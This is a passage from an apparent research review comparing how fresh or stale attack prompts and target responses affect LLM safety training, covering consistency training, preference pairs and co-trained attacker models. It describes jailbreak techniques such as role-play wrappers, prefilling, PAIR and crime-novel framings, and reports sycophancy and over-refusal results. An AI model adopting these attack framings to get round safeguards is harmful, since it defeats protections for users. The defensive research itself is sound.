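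Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model first needs varied responses, because it rarely writes anything good enough to learn from. Once it can write good responses, it benefits more from quality than from variety. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than the existing ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's score to only 13.5%, compared with 20.8% for the existing responses. After a first round on existing responses, the Llama-3 responses raised the score to 29.3%, compared with 23.8% for a second round on existing responses. Zephyr's own responses raised it the most in the second round, to 33.3%.

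They also propose choosing between the two sources by having the judge compare the model's current responses with the stored ones. If the current responses win more than half the time, the model should learn from those. Llama-3's won 62% of the time. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on stored responses, while the other three models started between 22% and 35%. The rule picked the better source in nearly every case. However, after Zephyr's first round on its own responses, the rule favored continuing with them when stored responses would have helped more.

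A developer could easily run this test on an archive. A leading developer's current model would probably beat its predecessors, and that result would favor using fresh responses. The advantage of existing data in this study may also depend on how varied that data is, since UltraFeedback contains answers from many models. An archive from one or two earlier checkpoints would be less varied, so it might not help even a weak model as much.

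The training method also matters. Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF, another method that trains on preference pairs, and the results were mostly similar. But when Llama-3 trained on existing responses and then on its own, its score fell from 28.9% to 12.7%, whereas the same sequence had raised it to 40.6% under DPO.

### Correcting for the age of a response

Reinforcement learning can adjust for the fact that an older model wrote a response. The usual adjustment gives each token (a word or part of a word) a weight:

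w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it

A token counts for more if the current model is more likely than the old one to write it. GRPO also ignores tokens whose weight has moved too far in the direction that training is pushing. Suppose a token in a good response had a probability of 20% under the old model and has 30% under the current one. Its weight is 1.5, so if the limit is 1.2, the token has no further effect. This keeps updates small when the responses are fresh, but many tokens in old responses are outside the limits before training on them begins.

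Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) trained models on mathematics using only responses that were at least 256 updates old. Standard GRPO did worse than with fresh responses, partly because its limits on updates excluded many of the tokens that the model was unsure about, which tend to be important steps in the reasoning. Without these limits, the models did much better for a while, sometimes as well as with fresh responses, but then training collapsed because some of the importance weights had become extreme. Zheng and colleagues call this pattern "prosperity before collapse".

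The paper's own method, M2PO, limits how widely the weights vary across a batch, so it drops only the most extreme tokens. Training stayed stable, and the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks matched the score from training on fresh responses. The paper concludes that old responses can be as informative as new ones, and that GRPO was wasting much of the information.

*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) also finds that old responses stay useful for much longer than people had assumed, provided that training deals with the instability they cause. It leaves larger models and subjects other than reasoning to future work. A method in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) beat M2PO by 1.4 points with even older responses. The instability is dangerous if left uncorrected. *BAPO* (2025) shows that under standard GRPO, the older the responses are,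 the faster the model's own responses lose variety, making it less able to find better answers.

These methods seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that shuffled old responses work badly. One likely reason is that IPO does not weight responses by their age. Another difference is that Tang and colleagues' online runs lasted 4,000 updates, so shuffling could move a response much more than 256 updates out of place.

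Applying the correction to a red-team archive would be difficult for other reasons. The developer needs to know how likely the old model was to write each token, so it must have kept either those probabilities or the old checkpoint. No such probability exists for a response that a contractor wrote. Weights also don't solve the coverage problem, because they can't add responses that the old checkpoint never wrote.

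The reward attached to each old response also has to be correct. A correct answer to a mathematics problem stays correct, so Zheng and colleagues could reuse old rewards safely. In safety training, the safety policy may have changed since the responses were scored, so the developer would have to score them again before reusing them.

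## Safety training on responses from earlier or different models

The previous section's evidence on old responses came mostly from mathematics and general helpfulness. A few studies have made similar comparisons in safety training, keeping the attack prompts the same while varying the source or age of the target responses.

If the prompts and the training method stay the same, any difference between the resulting models must come from the responses. These studies can therefore test the effect of stale targets but not of stale attacks, because every version of the training set contains the same attacks. In the earlier example of 1,000 stored attacks, they would replace all the targets but keep the 700 role-play prompts, no matter how few of them still worked.

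### How consistency training produces new targets

Irpan and colleagues studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. For jailbreaks, it works as follows:

1. The developer takes a plain harmful request, called the clean prompt.
2. It disguises the request in several ways, for example by adding a role-play or hiding it in a long list of harmless requests. These are the wrapped prompts.
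3. The current model answers both versions. The developer keeps a pair only if the model refuses the clean prompt and answers the wrapped one.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model for one pass through the data, with the wrapped prompt as input and the model's own refusal of the clean prompt as the target.

The filter in step 3 left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on how readily the model initially refused. It also kept stale attacks out of the experiment, since every attack that passed worked against the checkpoint that training started from.

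Irpan and colleagues also tried a version without target responses. It trains the model's activations (its internal numerical states) on the wrapped prompt to match those of the starting model on the clean prompt:

loss = the average over layers and positions of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

Here h is an activation of the model in training and h₀ is the corresponding activation of the starting model. The average covers only the text shared at the end of both prompts. This version stores no answers that could go stale, but it was much weaker against jailbreaks than training on responses. On the ClearHarm test set, it lowered the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 52.2%, while the latter lowered it to 2.9%.

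### Targets from an older model

Irpan and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on responses from an older one to measure the effect of stale targets. They first tested sycophancy, which is going along with a user's mistaken belief. The training prompts were multiple-choice questions in which the user favoured a wrong answer, and the stale responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, and its accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, without a suggested answer.

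| Model | Avoids wrong answer: untrained | Old targets | Fresh targets | MMLU: untrained | Old targets | Fresh targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.7% | 61.0% | 52.8% | 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 80.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 79.5% | 81.4% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
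| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 89.2% | 90.3% | 66.4% | 89.1% |

Fresh targets gave better results on both measures for every model, except for a tie on sycophancy for Gemma 2 2B. The old targets did the most damage to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, making it more sycophantic than before training and lowering its MMLU score by 24 points.

Age is only one possible cause. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weaker model from a different developer. Irpan and colleagues also consider its answers out of date by current quality standards. The result therefore mixes capability staleness with specification staleness.

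The jailbreak experiment is closer to what a developer with archived responses would do, because its stale responses came from the previous generation of the same model family. Gemma 2 generated the stale responses for Gemma 3, and Gemini 2.0 Flash generated those for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The next table averages results over two sets of jailbreaks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

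| Model | Targets | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Untrained | 70.1% | 93.8% |
| | Old | 11.3% | 82.8% |
| | Fresh | 27.0% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Untrained | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| | Old | 11.8% | 76.6% |
| | Fresh | 14.7% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untrained | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| | Old | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| | Fresh | 5.7% | 75.5% |

With old targets, the Gemma 3 models resisted more attacks but refused more harmless requests, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did the opposite. So changing the source of the responses moved each model along the trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but in no consistent direction. Some of this may be due to how the researchers chose which runs to report. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the run with the best combined score on separate data, but runs with similar combined scores can differ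 considerably in safety and over-refusal. The tests of harmless requests were also small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

All three models scored lower on MMLU after jailbreak training with old targets than with fresh ones: 64.3% against 65.9% for Gemma 3 4B, 81.1% against 82.7% for Gemma 3 27B, and 84.9% against 85.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap for Gemini is well within the margin of error. Untrained Gemini scored 90.3% in the sycophancy experiment, so both kinds of jailbreak training seem to have lowered its score by about five points, much more than the difference between them.

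Irpan and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash weren't outdated enough to do much harm, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo was. They add that the jailbreak tests recorded only whether the model refused, so worse answers wouldn't show up in the results. They leave open whether capability staleness is mainly about ability, style or something else.

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trained reasoning models on safety data from various sources. Training Qwen3-1.7B on safety responses from a DeepSeek model of similar size lowered its reasoning score by 22.6 points. The DeepSeek model was the weaker reasoner, which could explain the drop, but responses from a far larger DeepSeek model also lowered Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score, from 64.9% to 60.9%. On Qwen3-8B, training on the larger model's responses raised the average rate of safety errors (harmful answers and over-refusals) from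 19.6% to 29.4%, while training on Qwen's own responses to the same prompts lowered it to 4.5%.

The weakness of the model that wrote the responses therefore can't be the whole problem, and how closely they resemble the trained model's own responses probably matters too. That would also fit the mild effects in the jailbreak experiment, since neighbouring generations of a model family are likely to produce similar responses. Responses from another model can still work better. For an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 1,000 carefully selected examples from a larger model gave an error rate of 13.6%, compared with 19.1% for the model's own responses, although the two sets also used different prompts.

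### Responses that stay fresh throughout training

In Irpan and colleagues' method, the model generates the targets once, before training, so they are fresh only at the start. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their data "becomes increasingly off-policy during fine-tuning" for the same reason.

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, sample new responses at every training step instead. The method begins with two copies of the same model: a student, which training changes, and a teacher, which stays frozen. The student reads the wrapped prompt and writes a response. The teacher then reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The penalty on token t is:

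δₜ = log π(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens) − log π₀(yₜ | clean prompt, earlier tokens)

Here π is the student's probability and π₀ the teacher's. Suppose the student opens with "Sure", which had a 60% chance under the student and 1% under the teacher. The penalty is ln 60, or about 4.1, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If the student opens with "Sorry", at 10% for the student and 80% for the teacher, the penalty is about −2.1 and training makes "Sorry" more likely. Averaged over the student's responses, the sum of these penalties is a KL divergence like the one in the previous section, except that the two models read different prompts.

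This keeps the responses fresh but not the standard for judging them, which remains the starting model's behaviour on clean prompts.

For the jailbreak experiment, Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests, each with one jailbreak. They compared their method with ordinary consistency training, which freezes the model's responses before training. They tested the models on stored jailbreaks for 100 other requests, and against an attacker trained separately on each defended model by reinforcement learning. The attacker was trained on 15 requests and tested on 83 new ones, with 40 attempts at each. A request counted as broken if any attempt worked.

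| Test | Responses in training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attacks | Untrained | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| | Frozen | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| | Fresh | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Trained attacker | Untrained | 95% | 100% | 94% |
| | Frozen, in the results section | 12% | 4% | about 0% |
| | Frozen, in the appendix | 16.9% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| | Fresh | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The two methods performed almost the same against the stored attacks. Many of those attacks were weak, since they succeeded on only about a third of the requests even against the untrained models. The trained attacker revealed a difference between the methods on the two Qwen3 models, which a developer who only re-ran stored attacks would have missed.

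The size of that difference is unclear because the paper gives four inconsistent figures for the frozen responses. According to the abstract, models trained on them defended against 87% of requests on average, while the introduction gives 87% as the share the attacker broke, which is almost certainly a slip. The results section gives an average of 5% broken, and the appendix figures average 9.6%. The appendix is probably the best guide because it gives the sample size and margins of error, and its percentages correspond to 14 and 10 of the 83 requests. Leaving aside the introduction, models trained on frozen responses failed to defend against between 5% and 13% of requests on average, compared with less than 1% for models trained on fresh ones.

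Freshness may not fully explain the fresh method's advantage, however. For Qwen3-4B, the frozen method used one response per prompt and repeated it five times, while the fresh method sampled eight responses per prompt in each of 18 passes, or about 14,400 in total. The frozen method also used a learning rate ten times as high, and the two methods have different loss functions. A fairer test would also train the frozen method on thousands of varied responses.

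The higher learning rate may also have contributed to the damage that frozen responses did to other abilities. Training on them cut gpt-oss-20b's score on a mathematics test from 90.6% to 6.8%, so its perfect defence is unimpressive. With fresh responses, it scored 88.4%. But fresh responses didn't always preserve other abilities. Qwen3-8B's mathematics score fell from 80.8% to about 58% with either method.

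*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using five models and three sources of responses to prompts from the same dataset. In the frozen condition, which follows Lee and colleagues' method, the model writes its own refusals after an instruction to refuse, and an automated filter discards unsafe ones. In the fresh condition, the student model writes new responses, and a teacher with fixed weights that sees such an instruction scores them token by token. The table gives averages over the five models. The safety score counts both harmful answers and over-refusal. The last column shows the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that keeps rewriting its prompt based on the model's replies.

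| Source of responses | Safety score | Reasoning score | PAIR attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 67.2 | 68.3 | 42.8% |
| Larger external model | 74.5 | 63.8 | – |
| Own responses, frozen | 85.7 | 64.8 | 21.8% |
| Own responses, fresh | 89.7 | 67.9 | 22.0% |

Replacing another model's responses with a fixed set from the model being trained raised the safety score by 11 points. Sampling new responses during training added another four points and recovered most of the lost reasoning ability. This suggests that the most valuable step for an archive is to have the current model rewrite the target responses once.

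Against PAIR, fresh responses had no advantage on average and did worse on three of the five models. This conflicts with Han and colleagues' finding that fresh responses had an advantage only against an adaptive attacker. The studies used different models, attackers and training data, any of which might explain the conflict, but it is hard to claim from this evidence that fresh responses reliably protect against adaptive attackers.

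Fresh responses clearly helped against prefilling, an attack that forces the model to begin its answer with the opening words of a harmful one. The attack's success rate averaged 1.3% with fresh responses and 6.4% with frozen ones. Fu and colleagues found that the safety-instructed teacher and the untrained model disagree most in the first 10 tokens of a response, where the model usually commits to helping or refusing. The token-by-token penalty is largest where the two models disagree, whereas supervised fine-tuning weights all tokens equally. The gain may therefore come as much from the loss function as from the fresh responses.

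*EOPSA* (2026) points out that once the student is well into an unsafe answer, a teacher reading that answer no longer gives useful corrections. The teacher's special instructions also change its style, so part of the training signal concerns wording unrelated to safety.

Using frozen responses is still much faster. In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues' method, which uses frozen responses, took about 3 hours including data generation and had an average error rate of 29.7%. A method similar to Fu and colleagues', which uses fresh responses, took 37 hours and had an average error rate of 28.9%.

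### Preference pairs from several models

Mixing sources can do more harm in preference training. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the sources of the better and worse responses. They then used GPT-4o to judge how often each model gave fully harmful answers to 100 harmful requests.

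| Better response | Worse response | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people, from an existing dataset | Model's own | 64% | 56% | 68% | 56.5% |
| Larger models | Model's own | 50% | 62% | 68% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | 56% | 52% | 66% | 53.8% |
| Best of six similar models | Worst of the six | 26% | 17% | 40% | 28.3% |
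| Existing dataset | Existing dataset | 27% | 25% | 41% | 25.7% |
| Best of 11 models | Worst of the 11 | 30% | 5% | 39% | 22.2% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 16% | 3% | 29% | 14.3% |

Training on pairs made entirely of the model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models. The three worst methods all paired a good response from another source with the model's own bad one. On five general benchmarks, the methods' averages differed by at most two points for any model, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the difference in safety.

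Wang and colleagues think the models learned a shortcut based on style. If GPT-4o wrote every good response and the model being trained wrote every bad one, the model can satisfy the training objective by imitating GPT-4o's style without learning which content is harmful. In support of this, a linear classifier could tell the good responses from the bad ones almost perfectly in the GPT-4o pairs, but not in the self-generated pairs. The DPO loss on the GPT-4o pairs also fell almost to zero within the first few steps. Since DPO gives little weight to pairs that the model already separates well, the shortcut would end most of the learning early.

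The researchers couldn't identify the shortcut, however. The attack success rate was 51% originally, 49% after they matched the responses' average length, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs where both responses were equally relevant to the prompt. Pairs that were very hard for the classifier to separate also gave poor results, so an easy contrast isn't the only possible problem.

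The ranking is less firm than it looks in the table, because it also depends on the choice of judge. On a cruder measure that Wang and colleagues report, which looks for stock refusal phrases, attacks succeeded 54% of the time against models trained on their own responses, but only 36% of the time against those trained on the best and worst of 11 models. GPT-4o's judgement is probably more accurate, since a model can avoid harm without using a stock phrase.

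Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe the same choice in building a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video company. They compared two kinds of refusal as the better response in each safety pair, those written by people and those the model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. The worse response was the model's own answer. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned the text low probability. Training on them made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities, while training on its own refusals avoided both problems. Li and colleagues give no figures, so this is weaker evidence than a measured comparison, but they did have to choose one method for a model they released.

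Both results bear on how a developer should update old preference pairs. If the developer keeps an old checkpoint's bad response and replaces only the outdated good one with an answer from the current model, the two responses come from different sources, and the model could learn to tell old text from new. Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination, but their unmodified dataset pairs, in which other models wrote both responses, did about twice as well as the mixed pairs, so replacing one response could be worse than replacing neither. It is safer to have the current model write both responses. Irpan and colleagues do this in their DPO experiments, using the model's answer to the clean prompt as the better response and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the worse one. This lowered the attack success rate against Gemma 2 27B on ClearHarm from 71.3% to 1.8%.

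### When the model has no good answer to copy

A model trained on its own responses may learn its own mistakes. Irpan and colleagues accept that consistency training could make a model consistently unsafe, so their filter requires the model to refuse the clean prompt. Consistency training extends good behaviour to more prompts, but it can't create behaviour the model doesn't already have.

The sycophancy results suggest that ordinary errors do little harm. Gemma 3 4B gets about a third of MMLU questions wrong, so many of its fresh targets for similar questions were presumably wrong too. Its accuracy stayed at about 66% after training, so copying its own errors preserved them without adding new ones.

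Harmful requests that the model answers even without a disguise are harder to fix. Sampling several answers and keeping the safe ones isn't enough on its own. Lee and colleagues tried keeping a prompt only if all five of the model's sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter about 3% of the time, while one that it handles safely 95% of the time passes 77% of the time. The training set therefore consisted mostly of prompts that the model already handled safely, and Qwen3-8B's error rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. The full method, which includes an instruction to refuse, lowered it to 4.5%.

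A developer can check in advance whether such an instruction works by measuring how often it turns an unsafe answer into a safe one, which Fu and colleagues call the teacher flip rate. Across the instructions they trained with, the rate ranged from 9% to 78%, and the higher it was, the less harmful the trained model became. A low rate would suggest that the model has little good behaviour to copy. Lee and colleagues expect this problem in models that have had no safety training.

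Using the model's own responses as targets can also be a problem after a change of policy. Irpan and colleagues argue that consistency training solves specification staleness by design, because the targets reflect whatever the model has most recently learned. That holds only once the model follows the new policy on clean prompts. If OpenAI had just decided that a model may describe car thieves' methods in general terms, a model that still refused the plain question would generate new refusals as outdated as the contractor's. The developer would first have to teach the model the new policy on plain requests, or include the policy in the instructions when generating targets.

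If no instruction works, the developer needs another source of answers, and a red-team archive may provide one. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier method in which a model rewrites reference answers in its own words, but they set it aside because harmful requests usually come without safe reference answers. The archive contains such answers, at least for the attacks where somebody wrote a better response. The current model could rewrite those that still follow the rules, which might keep their content while removing the unfamiliar style that seems to cause much of the trouble.

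## Automated attackers that stay fixed or adapt during training

The studies in the previous section kept the attacks the same and varied the responses. Other researchers have varied the attacks by having a language model write them. The attacks can then be about as fresh as the developer is willing to pay for. From stalest to freshest, the usual designs are:

1. The defender (the model in safety training) trains on a fixed set of attack prompts.
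2. A fixed attacker model keeps writing new prompts but never learns from the results.
3. The developer retrains the attacker between rounds, against the newest defender.
4. The attacker and the defender learn together or take turns every few steps, which is called co-training.

Ge and colleagues' MART, described in the first section, updates the attacker between rounds. After four rounds, a model that began with little safety training produced up to 84.7% fewer rule-breaking answers to adversarial prompts. That figure compares the last defender with the first, so it includes the effect of training for longer and doesn't show how much the attacker's updates contributed.

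*MTSA* (2025) extended the approach to conversations. The attacker first learns to plan an attack over several turns, and then the attacker and the target improve alternately. Updating the attacker should matter more here than with single prompts, because stored conversations go out of date more easily.

Measuring the value of an adapting attacker requires training the same defender separately against a fixed attacker and an adapting one. Two of the main co-training studies did this, and another did not.

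### Self-play against a fixed set of attacks

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train one model as both attacker and defender in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. In their method, Self-RedTeam, the model receives a plain request, either harmful or harmless, and rewrites it as an attack. It then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender, without access to the reasoning it used as the attacker. A separate judge model labels the prompt and the answer. The attacker wins if a harmful request gets a harmful answer or a harmless request gets a refusal, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Reinforcement learning immediately updates the model on both roles, so the attacks always come from the current model.

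Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for training both sides. Suppose the defender gets a reward of zero for a plain refusal and a negative reward for a harmful answer. The defender can always refuse, so its average reward at equilibrium must be at least zero. If any prompt still got a harmful answer, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the average below zero, so at equilibrium every answer must be safe, at least according to the judge. However, the argument assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. A trained attacker writes only the kinds of prompt it has learned to write, and training may never reach an equilibrium.

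Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B either by self-play or by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks, in each case with and without extra training on ordinary conversations. The first three columns of results show the share of attack prompts that succeeded in three public benchmarks. HarmBench's attacks are jailbreaks that researchers had computed in advance against other models, and DAN's are jailbreaks that people shared online. WildJailbreak also includes harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, and the last column shows how many of those the model answered.

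| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 99.2% |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4% | 12.2% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 95.5% |
| Fixed attacks and conversations | 50.5% | 10.4% | 8.4% | 98.8% |
| Self-play and conversations | 37.2% | 10.6% | 6.4% | 96.9% |

Without the conversation data, self-play was clearly safer on all three benchmarks, but both models had become much worse at ordinary conversation. Their win rates on a standard test were 21% to 23%, compared with 37% for the untrained model. Adding the conversation data fixed this but also removed self-play's advantage on DAN. Self-play was still safer by 13 points on WildJailbreak and two on HarmBench, but it refused about two more harmless prompts in a hundred.

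The large gain on WildJailbreak should be read with some caution because the attacker rewrote plain requests from the same dataset during training. The test attacks were new, but the subjects and style of the requests were probably familiar.

The defender trained on fixed attacks soon became almost perfectly safe against them, so by the reasoning in the theory section, it could have learned very little from them after that. Self-play kept supplying attacks that sometimes worked. It took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed attacks, except on Llama 3.1 8B with the conversation data, where the two took about the same time.

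Liu and colleagues also ran three adaptive attackers. PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% against the original Qwen2.5-14B to 10.8% after self-play. X-Teaming attacks over several turns, and its success rate fell only from 76% to 66%. These tests compare self-play against no safety training, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the adapting opponent.

### A fixed attacker that keeps writing new prompts

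Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue against using one model as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. Their method, AdvGame, trains a separate attacker and defender at the same time. At each step, the attacker writes two versions of a request and the defender gives two answers to each. A judge model picks the better attack and the better answer, and the attacker and defender learn from these choices with DPO.

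AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal. In a strict zero-sum game, an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to give real help with harmful requests and evasive answers to harmless ones.

In the ablation, the attacker learned to write in the required format, but its attacks did not succeed more often. The table shows attack success rates against Qwen2.5-7B for this version and two others, each of which changes one feature of the full method.

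| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models write the training data | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The adapting attacker helped, but the fixed one achieved nearly all of the improvement on HarmBench, 87% of it on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Both of the other changes hurt the results more than fixing the attacker did. Training with a fixed attacker and a good judge would have produced a safer model than training with an adapting attacker and a worse judge.

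The fixed opponent did better here than in Liu and colleagues' study, where fixed attacks achieved about half to two-thirds of self-play's improvement on WildJailbreak. This may be because a fixed attacker still writes a different prompt every time, so the defender can't memorize a limited set. If so, part of the benefit usually credited to adaptation comes from an unlimited supply of prompts. The studies also differ in their models, judges and training methods, so this is only a guess. A study comparing fixed prompts, a fixed attacker and an adapting attacker under the same conditions would test this explanation.

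The last row of the table suggests that fresher data are not always better. In the full method, running averages of the two models' recent weights generate the attacks and answers, so the data lag slightly behind the models in training. When the current models generated the data instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Paulus and colleagues think the averages keep the models from overreacting to recent changes. But the full method also releases the averaged model, and averaging weights might make a model more robust regardless of how old its training data are.

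The result reversed when GRPO replaced DPO. The success rate on WildJailbreak was 22.3% when the current models wrote the data and 55.6% when the averaged models did. The best age for training data therefore seems to depend on the algorithm, as it did with the mathematics problems in the section on preference data.

The increase in over-refusal varied widely between models. After the full training, the share of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that Qwen2.5-7B answered fell from 100% to 94.4%, while Llama 3.1 8B's share fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to its attacker, which was too weak to write a wide range of harmless prompts that look like attacks. They don't report over-refusal for the fixed attacker, so training against it, which gave slightly worse safety, could also have led to fewer needless refusals.

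Attack success rates can be misleading without figures for how often a model answers harmless prompts. Paulus and colleagues also tested a model from Lifelong Safety Alignment, a method that trains the attacker and the defender in turn for two rounds. Attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded against it 0.1% of the time, far less often than against AdvGame's Llama model, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless prompts.

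Their tests of Self-RedTeam were less favourable than Liu and colleagues' own. DAN attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time against a Qwen2.5-7B model supplied by Liu and colleagues, the same rate as before training. Liu and colleagues report a fall from 39.0% to 22.2% for the same base model. The two teams used different judges, and perhaps different versions of the trained model. Improvements on DAN, whose jailbreaks were written by people rather than a model, look less reliable than those on WildJailbreak.

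### Co-training with GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got GRPO to work for co-training in a method they call AdvGRPO. The attacker first trains alone against a fixed GPT-4.1. Then the attacker and a Qwen2.5-7B defender take turns training for 10 steps each. Half of the requests the defender receives are harmless, and it earns a reward for answering those helpfully.

Training against the larger of two attackers made the defender safer but also made it refuse more harmless prompts. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak and from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN. The defender answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 99.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter attacker, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak was higher, at 31.7%, but the defender answered 95.6% of the harmless prompts.

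Bullwinkel and colleagues place these results beside AdvGame's, but the comparison is unreliable because the teams judged answers differently. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that look harmful, AdvGRPO's defender answered 93.6% and AdvGame's answered 81.2%, but the same Qwen model scored 95.6% in the AdvGRPO paper and 82.4% in the AdvGame paper before training. Each method therefore lowered the score by only one or two points.

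AdvGRPO never froze the attacker during co-training, so its results can't show whether the attacker's adaptation helped. Its ablation also tests slightly fresher opponents by having the two models take turns training, switching after every step. The table gives average attack success rates over three runs.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, turns of 10 steps | 4.9% | 21.8% | 22.9% |
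| Turns of one step | 6.0% | 22.9% | 28.2% |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1% | 32.1% | 29.4% |

Shorter turns did not help, and the small differences are within the variation between runs. An opponent 10 steps old is evidently recent enough. The attacker's initial skill seems to matter more, although the results without prior training varied a lot. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when both models start untrained, the defender dominates, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. Nearly all attacks then fail, so GRPO has few groups with both successes and failures to learn from.

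### Attackers that settle on a few tricks

Even a fully up-to-date attacker can produce poor training data. Reinforcement learning rewards it for any attack that works, so once it finds a reliable one, it has little incentive to find others. The defender then trains on attacks that are recent but nearly all alike.

Bullwinkel and colleagues saw little variety in their own attackers, which nearly always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel. They tried two methods of keeping the attackers' word choices more varied. One made the attacks somewhat less alike but lowered their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the other changed almost nothing. Even the more varied attacks mostly used the same basic idea with a different fictional or professional setting. They suspect that this narrowness explains why their defender remained weak against DAN, but they didn't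 test this by training on more varied attacks.

However, they measured the loss of variety against a fixed GPT-4.1, so their figures don't show that co-training causes it. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed defender may be the bigger problem. When they trained an attacker against one, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic made up more than 30%. This is probably because an adapting defender eventually learns to block the attacker's most common tactic, so the attacker has to find another.

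Adaptation doesn't always prevent the collapse, though. In *DACE*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested the attacker from MAGIC, an earlier co-training method, on four models it hadn't trained against. Its success rate fell from 43.9% halfway through training to 14.3% by the end, below the 33.5% of the base model used for comparison. The attacker had become worse at attacking models in general while adapting to one defender, so its failures against that defender would have been weak evidence that the defender was safe.

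Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, also from Microsoft, tried to reproduce Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding during co-training. A Qwen2.5-14B attacker learned with GRPO, and a Phi-4-mini defender learned with DPO. Each of the 12 rounds updated the attacker twice and then the defender once. Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, converted the texts into vectors with a language model, and measured how far apart the attacks on the same request were:

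diversity retained = total of the average distances for the trained attacker / the same total for the untrained attacker

A value of 1 means no change. Before training, Tava decided to count a reduction as real only if the whole 95% confidence interval was below 0.75. The attacker also had to remain effective, because otherwise the loss of variety might only mean that training had broken the attacker.

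| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained, round 4 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained, round 8 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Diversity retained, round 12 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Round 12, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First attempts that succeed, round 12 | 85% | 58% | 77% |

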